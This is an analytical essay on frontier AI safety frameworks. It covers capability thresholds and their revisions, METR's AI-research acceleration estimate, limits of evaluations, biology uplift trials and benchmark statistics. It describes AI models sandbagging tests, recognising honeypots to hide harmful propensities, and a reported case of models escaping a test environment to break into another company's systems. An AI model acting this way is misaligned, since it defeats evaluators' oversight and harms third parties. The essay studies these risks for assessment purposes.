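Astra's release makes sense on the burden-of-proof view, because a Critical model can be acceptable if its safeguards are good enough. It is hard to understand if a high tier means "unsafe". Justifying the release would take evidence that the refusals hold and that the testers with full access are trustworthy, and the label "Critical" doesn't provide that evidence.

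Precautionary classification also makes the labels less informative. When developers put doubtful cases into the higher tier, "High" covers both models that have shown the ability and models that might have it. A developer who wants to compare two High models has to look at their test results.

### Mythos 5 and the wording of a threshold

Precaution can resolve uncertainty about what a model can do, but not a dispute over what the threshold means. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, but judged that it had not crossed CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

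The policy's definition of the threshold makes the two findings compatible. To cross it, a model must enable a well-resourced team to do everything from designing the weapon to spreading it without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. In footnotes, Anthropic suggests that the team would have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, and that the weapon would be at least as destructive as COVID-19. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

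Suppose a team needs two years to develop such a weapon with a specialist's help, and a model cuts that to one. If the team still can't finish without the specialist, the model has given it significant uplift without crossing the threshold.

Setting the threshold at replacing a specialist makes sense if most teams fail for lack of one. A model that replaces specialists would then make many more teams dangerous, while one that only speeds up the work would help the few teams that already have a specialist. But those few may be the most likely to succeed. In the formula, any increase in their chance of success adds to expected harm, so finding that a model has not crossed CB-2 does not establish that its added risk is negligible.

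The result also depends on recent wording. According to Anthropic's policy updates page (2026), the company revised this threshold on 26 May, two weeks before the card, to make it "better track the threat model of concern". A related threshold in the March 2025 version covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons development of moderately resourced state programmes. A finding of significant uplift to well-resourced actors comes much closer to that older wording, although not all threat actors are state programmes. Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its revisions, so outsiders can compare the texts, but they cannot tell from them whether the company would have reached the same verdict under the old definition.

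The verdict had smaller consequences than one might expect. For a model above CB-2, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which even well-resourced attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably or to cause a catastrophe with stolen weights.

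### A threshold for speed

Anthropic's threshold for automated research has needed even more interpretation. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It can also cross it through "dramatic acceleration", which requires AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. If effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold at double speed, because two years' growth (9 × 9) would fit into one.

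In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but warned that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, rather than relying on that judgement alone. It had promised such reports for every later model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In effect, Anthropic accepted part of a higher tier's burden of proof without placing the model in that tier.

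Anthropic clarified the threshold's definition in April and revised it in July. Under the July wording, the threshold is not crossed if the overall pace of progress is steady or slowing, even if AI is making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be. Anthropic reasoned that a steady pace might continue without accelerating, whereas the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway improvement.

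METR then spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic's research. Its 5 November report estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times their pace before October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration as of October 2026 to AI. The central estimate is just below a doubling, and the interval extends well to either side of a factor of two. METR's Ajeya Cotra nevertheless read the findings and the policy as showing that the threshold had "already been crossed", in a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

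Anthropic warned in a stock-market filing of 2 November that it might be approaching the threshold, and indicated in the updated version of 10 November that the threshold should count as met, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026). The policy allows this even at 1.9, because it covers a doubling the company expects as well as one it observes. An outside investigation preceded this change, though Anthropic redacted some of the findings that mattered most to METR's conclusions about risk.

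### Developers set and change their own requirements

A burden of proof normally falls on someone who cannot rewrite it, but frontier developers write the thresholds, choose the tests, judge the results, decide whether the safeguards are good enough, and can change any of this later. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic changed the standard so that its security no longer had to stop any sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that misuse by large numbers of people was more likely to come from a widely shared jailbreak than from a stolen model, and that few employees were capable of the theft. That may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed a standard that it had to meet itself.

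The most disputed revision concerned pausing. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026) explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it must delay a model that has passed the automated-research threshold if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all the relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic has not yet matched their protections.

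Anthropic argues in its defence that the total risk depends on every developer. If it stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, made the same argument to the press. The company conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. In a post quoted in City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* (2026), it also blamed the political climate, which it said had put competitiveness and growth ahead of safety.

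This may be a sound argument for continuing to build models, but it doesn't show that any particular model is safe. The new policy reflects this difference by requiring Anthropic to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from everyone else's models. If the comparison with other developers' models plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the risk report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board. Anthropic's rules therefore allow it to release a model in its highest tier without having shown that the risk is contained.

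OpenAI may similarly adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* (2025). OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with admitting the change in advance but accuses it of breaking promises that people had relied on. In a second post, he argues that trust in Anthropic is what ultimately matters, because the company can rewrite the policy at any time.

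Anthropic's conduct since then gives both sides some evidence. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general releases of new frontier models until it was better at flagging misuse. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it. Anthropic slowed down without the old pledge, but it also chose when to slow down and how much progress would be enough to resume.

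Self-reporting has a mixed record too. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so the evidence for the tier itself was flawed. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated the model's capabilities. The public learned of the lapse because the company reported it, and had to rely on the company's own assessment of how much it mattered.

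Anthropic accepts much of this objection. Its policy recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and which arguments are adequate. OpenAI also called for common standards in a November 2026 proposal, covered by Anews in *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). For now, Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements but cannot stop a release.

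## Two objections: tests cannot prove safety, and scores overstate danger

The inability argument and the tier system both rely on tests to place a model on the correct side of a threshold. Some critics think a low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, while others think a high score is weak evidence that it is dangerous.

### What a failed test leaves open

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues against relying on low scores. Barnett and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. A model that breaks into a practice network shows that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability if the testers chose poor prompts, gave it too few tools or stopped too soon.

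Testers can get better results from a model by trying harder, but they have no way to know when they have reached its limit. More training, fine-tuning or a better harness can turn failure into success, sometimes dramatically. A model can also learn a skill from material in its instructions, without retraining. Suppose a dangerous task takes five skills, and in tests a model performs three well and narrowly fails at the other two. The model seems unable to do the task, but a user who supplies worked examples of the two missing skills might get the model to complete it.

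Even a passing score doesn't show how far a model's ability extends beyond the test. A model that answers 60 per cent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably answer about 60 per cent of further questions from the same set. But real attackers work on problems from outside that set, and with fewer restrictions than the testers had, they may be able to get the model to do much more.

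### When warning signs come too late

Developers test at intervals, so they need some assurance that a model won't become dangerous between tests. Many look for warning-sign capabilities, which are easier abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. If a model lacks the easier ability, the developer assumes training can safely continue for a while. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies both discussed this kind of safety buffer.

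The approach requires that warning signs exist, that testers can measure them, and that the gap before the danger is wide enough for a test to fall inside it. Imagine a developer that tests its models at 4, 16 and 64 units of training compute (all the numbers here are invented):

- If the warning sign appears at 10 units and the danger at 100, the test at 16 catches the warning sign with plenty of time left.
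- If they appear at 20 and 50, the test at 16 finds nothing, and by the test at 64 the model is already dangerous.
- If a single improvement in training produces both at 20, there is no warning period, and testing more often wouldn't create one.

Better algorithms or elicitation methods could also produce both abilities without more raw compute, so a testing schedule based only on compute might miss the change.

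This argument shows that warning signs can fail, but it doesn't show how often. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's models did reach the company's tiers in the expected order, about seven months apart. That isn't long if safeguards for the higher tier take many months to build.

### Why misalignment is harder to test for than misuse

Barnett and Thiergart separate misuse, in which a person uses a model to cause harm, from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Misuse involves only the abilities that people can get the model to use. Testers therefore have the clear but difficult goal of being better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. A misaligned system, however, might use abilities that no human tester has found.

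If a system recognised a hacking test, it could hide its abilities by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Fine-tuning may counter this when trainers have examples of the right answers, as they do for known software flaws, but they can't supply examples of a kind of attack that no human has thought of.

Even a perfect test of ability would not show what an autonomous system would choose to do. Evaluators can investigate its choices with a honeypot, a staged situation in which the system seems able to do harm without anyone noticing. A system that does the harm has revealed a dangerous propensity, but one that behaves well may be well-intentioned or may have recognised the trap. Good behaviour in a honeypot therefore does not prove that a system is safe, just as failure on a capability test does not prove that it lacks the ability.

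Tests before release can also come too late. A developer can test a model for misuse after training and still decide not to release it, but a misaligned model could do damage before those tests, during training or while the company's own staff were using it.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that tests for misuse could work in principle, but testers would have to find every route to harm that attackers could exploit. Testers have some advantages, because they can use versions of the model without safety training or fine-tune it for dangerous tasks. They lose these advantages if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Testers can probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a state's specialists, whose full abilities are secret. In 2024 Barnett and Thiergart thought existing tests were extremely likely to miss important threats or fail to draw out everything a model could do.

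The study of gpt-oss by Wallace and colleagues came closer to their standard than most tests. But because OpenAI then released the weights, attackers could work on the same model for much longer, using methods that didn't exist at the time of the study. Given the concession, the inability argument is more persuasive for a closed model facing a limited class of attackers than for an open-weight model that anyone can attack.

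### Deciding without proof

The usual reply is that every safety-critical field makes decisions without proof. If regulators required proof that a product was harmless, they could never approve anything. When 3,000 people take a medicine in a trial and none has a particular side effect, regulators can be 95 per cent confident that it affects fewer than about 1 in 1,000 patients, but they can't rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000. They may still approve the drug because its benefits are large enough, and then watch for rare harms once more people take it.

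This reply is right about proof, but Barnett and Thiergart make the narrower claim that a model's failure on a test is not, by itself, strong evidence that it lacks an ability. In the earlier example of a model near the frontier, failure lowered the chance that the model had a dangerous ability from 30 per cent to about 8. If the tests would catch the ability only 40 per cent of the time, instead of 80, failure lowers that chance only to about 20 per cent. Failure is evidence in both cases, but its strength depends on the catch rate, which testers rarely know.

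Drug regulators have an easier problem, because patients in a trial can be reasonably similar to later patients, whereas test tasks are not a random sample of what attackers will try. If a model could recognise a test and hide dangerous behaviour, which a drug cannot do, the catch rate might also fall as the model became more capable. Deciding without proof is therefore easiest to defend for weak models and for misuse, and hardest for highly capable systems that act on their own.

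Barnett and Thiergart still want developers to test their models. They recommend stricter thresholds to allow for what tests miss, outside auditors with the same access as the developer, and a halt when a model crosses a threshold, lasting until the developer can make a more principled case for safety. They acknowledge that they don't have an adequate replacement for capability tests as the main basis for assurance. The practical disagreement is over whether developers should release models on imperfect evidence in the meantime or wait.

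### High scores, but no observed attack

The second objection is that developers treat high scores as signs of danger without evidence that anyone has been harmed. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that warnings of AI-enabled biological catastrophe rest on limited evidence and theory, because no such attack has happened. In October 2026, Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own.

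The absence of attacks is only slightly reassuring. Biological attacks were rare before AI because few people had both the motive and the skill. Suppose, using invented figures, that one attack would happen every 50 years on average without AI and every 25 years with it. The chance of three years without an attack would be about 94 per cent at the lower rate and 89 per cent at the higher one, so three such years would barely help anyone tell which rate was true.

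Sceptics also offer a reason why high scores might not lead to harm. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that instructions for most of the relevant laboratory techniques have been available for decades, but beginners lack tacit knowledge, the judgement and manual skill that people learn through practice, usually with a mentor. Even moving small amounts of liquid accurately can take a student more than 50 attempts. If lack of practical skill is the main obstacle for novices, a model that answers virology questions better than virologists may still be of little use to them.

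In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak reply that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so society shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. Both sides make claims about what people can do with a model's help, and testing the model alone can't settle that.

### Testing people instead of models

Uplift trials, which compare people with and without a model, were uncommon in July 2025. That month, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven developers, Anthropic. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word presumes that the model helps.

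Models have helped people a great deal on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert baseline. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so for now a model's own score can greatly exceed what an inexperienced user gets from it. On one virology test, experts averaged 22 per cent, novices with models 28 per cent and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

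In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a laboratory. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups: 77 could use AI models and the internet, and 76 could use only the internet. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, both groups attempted five tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Staff gave safety training but no technical help. The models had no safety classifiers to block biology requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

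The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Hong and colleagues also combined results across all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded, so it is weaker evidence than an analysis planned in advance.

| Result | With AI models | Internet only | Success with AI relative to internet only (95% interval) |
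|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times, just short of statistical significance |
| Core tasks, combined estimate | | | 1.32 times (0.69 to 2.35) |
| Typical task, combined estimate | | | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |

People with AI models also progressed further. A larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. But both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

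### Why "no significant difference" does not mean no effect

A trial can fail to detect a real effect if too few people succeed in either group. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, but only nine people across both groups did. With two more successes, the AI group would have finished ahead of the internet group.

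They calculated that a trial with so few successes would have had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if the models had doubled the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance if the models had tripled them. A null result was therefore likely even if the models gave substantial help.

The combined estimate gives a value for the added chance of success in the formula for expected harm. If 6.6 per cent of people complete the core tasks with only the internet, a ratio of 1.32 adds about 2 percentage points. The interval runs from about 2 points lower to 9 points higher. An increase in the middle of that range would matter if many people made attempts, although the trial's tasks were far from a complete attack.

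The result still partly favours the sceptics. The combined estimate makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models more than roughly tripled novices' success on a typical task. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of the AI group would finish, compared with 12 per cent of the internet group. According to one of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), high benchmark scores had encouraged several people to expect too much, and the result led them to lower their estimates of current risk.

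A larger effect in the laboratory wouldn't necessarily increase attacks by the same proportion, either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered what would follow if a future repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

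### The trial used mid-2025 models

The AI group began with models such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. Newer models became available during the trial, but participants had only a few weeks with GPT-5 and a few days with Claude Opus 4.1. As of November 2026, no published laboratory trial appears to have tested novices using 2026 models.

The closest substitute is a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND, a research institute. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as choosing the right ones, but many had requested several options, only some of them correct. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used the wrong DNA and four more used the wrong method. That left 29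 who could have succeeded, of whom 12 did.

The success rate at the bench was 41 per cent for those 29, compared with 21 per cent if all 56 are counted as ready to succeed. Bad advice from the models therefore explains part of what had looked like a lack of practical skill. It may not explain all of it, since people who made the wrong choices on a computer might also have struggled more at the bench. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the errors they found and cope better with badly written questions. These improvements are a reason to expect more uplift in a new trial, but the researchers didn't run one.

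The original trial could have overstated or understated the help real attackers would get. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain the materials themselves. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, so more practised users might have done better.

The METR article proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the quicker benchmark tests that developers use for each release. This would suit closed models, whose developers could strengthen the safeguards if a later trial found a problem, but not open-weight releases, which developers can't reverse. The article also recommends building safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because the work can take months.

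### Added risk depends on the baseline

Even a successful uplift trial wouldn't settle whether releasing another model would add to the risk from what people can already do with existing tools. This added risk is called marginal risk.

Developers use this idea to play down alarming answers. In April 2026, SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* relayed a New York Times report that biosecurity experts had obtained detailed advice from chatbots on turning pathogens into weapons. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said that such answers reflected public information and did not enable real-world harm. But public information can still be hard to use. SecureBio's Jasper Götting told Transformer that getting a complete answer to one question is very different from searching for all the pieces and probably failing to find them.

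How much a model helps someone cause harm also depends on who is using it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes this as distance to harm. It compares reaching a harmful outcome to getting over a gate with a ladder whose rungs are money, materials, expertise and equipment. AI can add some of the missing rungs. Advice on failed experiments may leave a novice far from causing harm but give a well-equipped laboratory the last rung it needs. CSIS therefore recommends testing what novices, experts, organisations and states can each achieve with and without a model, whereas the novice trial covers only the first group.

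The harder problem is that the baseline moves. In an invented example, people succeed at a task 5 per cent of the time with only the internet, 12 per cent with last year's model and 15 per cent with a new one. The new model adds 3 points over last year's, which is the increase the developer could prevent by withholding it if last year's model remains available. AI has added 10 points altogether over the internet alone. Once the new model is out, 15 per cent becomes the baseline for the next release, so the series of small steps that Wallace and colleagues warned about can go unnoticed.

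Hong and colleagues measured the total effect of AI, because they blocked the internet group from using AI models. A developer that gave its control group last year's models would measure only what the new model adds, and could get a reassuring result even as the overall danger grew. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem in some of their biology thresholds by using the tools of 2021 or 2023 as a fixed baseline. But a fixed baseline becomes harder to test against as AI becomes part of ordinary life. It can also exaggerate how much safety a developer would gain by withholding one model when similar ones can already be downloaded.

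### Capability that reached real systems

The objection that scores overstate danger is weakest for cyberattacks, because a model can carry out an entire attack on computers, without buying materials or learning laboratory skills. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, found 18 previously unknown vulnerabilities in real software and produced 11 patches. These systems were working for defenders, but attackers also need to find vulnerabilities. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

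Biology has no comparable case of harm, but CSIS describes a 2026 study in which researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and obtained 16 working viruses. The work required experts, specially trained models and extensive laboratory screening, so the study offers little support for fears about novices. It does show that AI can contribute to difficult biological work when its users already have the skills and equipment that the novices lacked.

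## Does one ranking track every dangerous capability?

Anyone who infers safety from an overall ranking assumes that a model that ranks lower is also weaker in every dangerous domain, from breaking into networks to growing viruses. Researchers can test this assumption statistically, but most of their data come from ordinary benchmarks.

### How many benchmarks become one number

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes an overall ranking called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's general ability and the benchmark's difficulty, plus a remainder that neither explains:

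score = σ(α × (C − D)) + remainder

C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, measured on the same scale. The slope α sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Ho and colleagues put GPT-4 at 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2.0 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of 23 per cent for GPT-4 and 88 per cent for GPT-5. If GPT-5 actually scored 80 per cent, its remainder would be −8 points. For an easier benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 0, the formula predicts more than 99 per cent for both models, so their predicted scores would barely differ.

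Nobody can measure C, D or α directly. Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and used a standard fitting program to find the values that kept the remainders small overall. Most models had scores on only a few of the benchmarks, but the method can still compare two models with no benchmark in common, because other models' scores link the benchmarks.

Epoch scales the index in arbitrary units, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities. The audit sorts the index's benchmarks into coding, mathematics, agentic tasks (multi-step work, often with tools), knowledge and writing. None of these groups is specifically about weapons or cyberattacks, so the index tracks those dangers only if they rise along with ordinary abilities. The index also depends on how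 Epoch divides the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding information.

### How much the number explains

One general ability explains much of the variation between models' benchmark scores. The formula accounts for an average of 71 per cent of it on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. These figures correspond to correlations of roughly 0.84 and 0.90 between predicted and actual scores. They somewhat overstate how well the formula predicts, because Ho and colleagues chose C, D and α to fit the same scores.

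They also tested the index against METR's time horizon, which is not one of the benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. They fitted a line relating the index to the time horizon for about 60 per cent of the models and used the rest to check it. The index accounted for 85 per cent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 per cent for single benchmarks. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so this result supports using the index to track cyberattack capability more than biological capability.

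Individual benchmarks agree less closely with one another. When Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks ranked models, the median correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for those in different categories. The index should do better than any one benchmark, because combining many scores cancels some of the noise. But the lower correlation across categories suggests that part of what a benchmark measures is specific to its subject.

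Some of what the index misses follows a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its general ability predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that the largest pattern remaining after removing general ability was a profile common among Claude models, which are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. If models that are better at coding also tend to be better at hacking, a model with this profile could be more dangerous in cybersecurity than its overall rank suggests.

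Researchers disagree about whether there is only one general factor. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one by Burnell and colleagues that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one by Ilić that found a single factor. The blog attributes such conflicts partly to the tests, which may cover too few kinds of ability. Even a distinct dangerous skill cannot appear as a separate factor if no benchmark measures it.

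### Hazardous knowledge and general ability in 2024

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) directly compared models' general ability with their scores on tests of dangerous knowledge. They mainly wanted to find out whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety actually measured general ability. If so, a developer could train a larger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety.

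Ren and colleagues applied principal component analysis to models' scores on 12 capability benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination captured 70.8 per cent of the variation among 26 chat models and 78.3 per cent among 27 base models, which had not been trained further to act as assistants. They used it as each model's capability score, then calculated how closely the models' ranking on that score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. They scored every safety benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

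| What the benchmark measures | Correlation of safety with general ability, chat models |
|---|---|
| Lack of hazardous biological knowledge | −0.88 |
| Lack of hazardous chemical knowledge | −0.81 |
| Lack of hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | −0.86 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (three methods) | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Lack of social bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
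| Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |

The first three rows come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. The negative signs mean that more capable models had more of this knowledge. These correlations were stronger than the average of 0.675 between ordinary capability benchmarks, so the hazard tests worked much like tests of general ability.

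This supports using a general ranking to decide which models need closer study. It provides less support for comparing two models near the frontier, because the models in the study ranged from a version of Qwen with half a billion parameters to the much larger Mixtral 8x22B. A model that struggles with basic questions will also struggle with questions about pathogens. WMDP also tests knowledge rather than the ability to give practical help with an attack. Nobody appears to have published a replication with 2026 models.

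The jailbreak results matter for the other terms in the formula for expected harm. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, but the correlations were weak. General ability is therefore a poor predictor of how well a model resists jailbreaking.

### How often the lower-ranked model is the more dangerous one

A correlation of 0.9 sounds close to perfect, but it leaves more room for reversals than one might expect. Let ρ be the correlation between the index and one dangerous capability. If both are measured from their averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread, then:

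dangerous capability = ρ × index + √(1 − ρ²) × remainder

Suppose that the remainders follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that one model's remainder has no connection with another's. Model A is d standard deviations above model B on the index, so A should lead by ρd in the dangerous capability on average. The two remainders can widen or reverse that lead. Since the variances of independent quantities add, their combined effect has a standard deviation of √(2(1 − ρ²)). B is the more dangerous model whenever the remainders favour it by more than ρd, which happens with probability

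Φ(−ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. For ρ = 0.9 and d = 0.5, the fraction is −0.45/0.616, or −0.73, and the probability is about 23 per cent.

| Correlation ρ | Gap d = 0.5 | Gap d = 1 | Gap d = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 32% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 23% | 7% | 0.2% |
| 0.95 | 14% | 2% | below 0.1% |

Ho and colleagues' ability estimates for 17 well-known models, from Claude 2.0 to GPT-5, have a standard deviation of about 0.37. GPT-5 is about half a standard deviation above o4-mini, both at their high reasoning settings. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.9 with some dangerous capability, there would be nearly a one in four chance that o4-mini was more capable than GPT-5 in that domain. The difference might be too small to matter, since the chance that o4-mini led by at least half a standard deviation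 would be only about 6 per cent.

A reversal becomes more likely as the number of domains grows. With three dangerous capabilities and unrelated remainders, B has about a 55 per cent chance of beating A in at least one if d = 0.5 (1 − 0.77³), and about a 20 per cent chance if d = 1. The EU Code addresses part of this problem by comparing models on each benchmark separately.

### Where the calculation can go wrong

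The correlation and the gap between two models have to be measured on the same group of models. Epoch AI cautions that benchmarks covering a wide span of years show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose ρ is 0.9 across several years of models, but this year's models are only 0.3 times as spread out on the index. The correlation among this year's models would then be about 0.53. If two of them are one standard deviation apart by this year's spread, the chance of a reversal is 33 per cent. Combining that gap with the multi-year correlation of 0.9 would wrongly give 7 per cent.

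A ranking of frontier models is easy to misread because their scores are so close. Ho and colleagues found the ten most capable models within about 0.2 units of one another, at a time when the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year. The order of such models is weak evidence of which is the most dangerous in a particular domain.

The assumption that remainders are unrelated also fails in practice, as the pattern among Claude models shows. Two models from the same developer probably share some strengths and weaknesses, and the shared ones cancel out when the models are compared. If their remainders had a correlation of 0.5, the 23 per cent chance in the first example would fall to 15 per cent. A developer therefore has more reason to trust a ranking of its own models than one that includes a competitor's, provided it trained its own in similar ways.

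Specialised training is a more serious problem, because it can raise a dangerous capability without moving the index much. If training on pathogen data raises the biological ability of the lower-ranked model B by s standard deviations, the probability that B exceeds the higher-ranked model in that ability becomes Φ((s − ρd) / √(2(1 − ρ²))). With ρ = 0.9, d = 1 and s = 1, it rises from 7 to 56 per cent.

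How large s can be depends on the domain and the method. Wallace and colleagues got only slight gains from fine-tuning gpt-oss for cyberattacks, which suggests that s is small for that model and that training. The model's larger gains in biology came partly from removing refusals, so they overstate s. Training can also lower a dangerous capability. Unlearning, for example, tries to remove hazardous knowledge from a model while preserving the rest, and WMDP was created partly to measure how well such methods work. If unlearning worked, the higher-ranked of two models could be the safer one in biology.

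### OpenAI's proposal to measure progress by perplexity

A general measure may be more useful for deciding when developers should stop and look for new dangers. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed such a use in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. His measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a text of N tokens:

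perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

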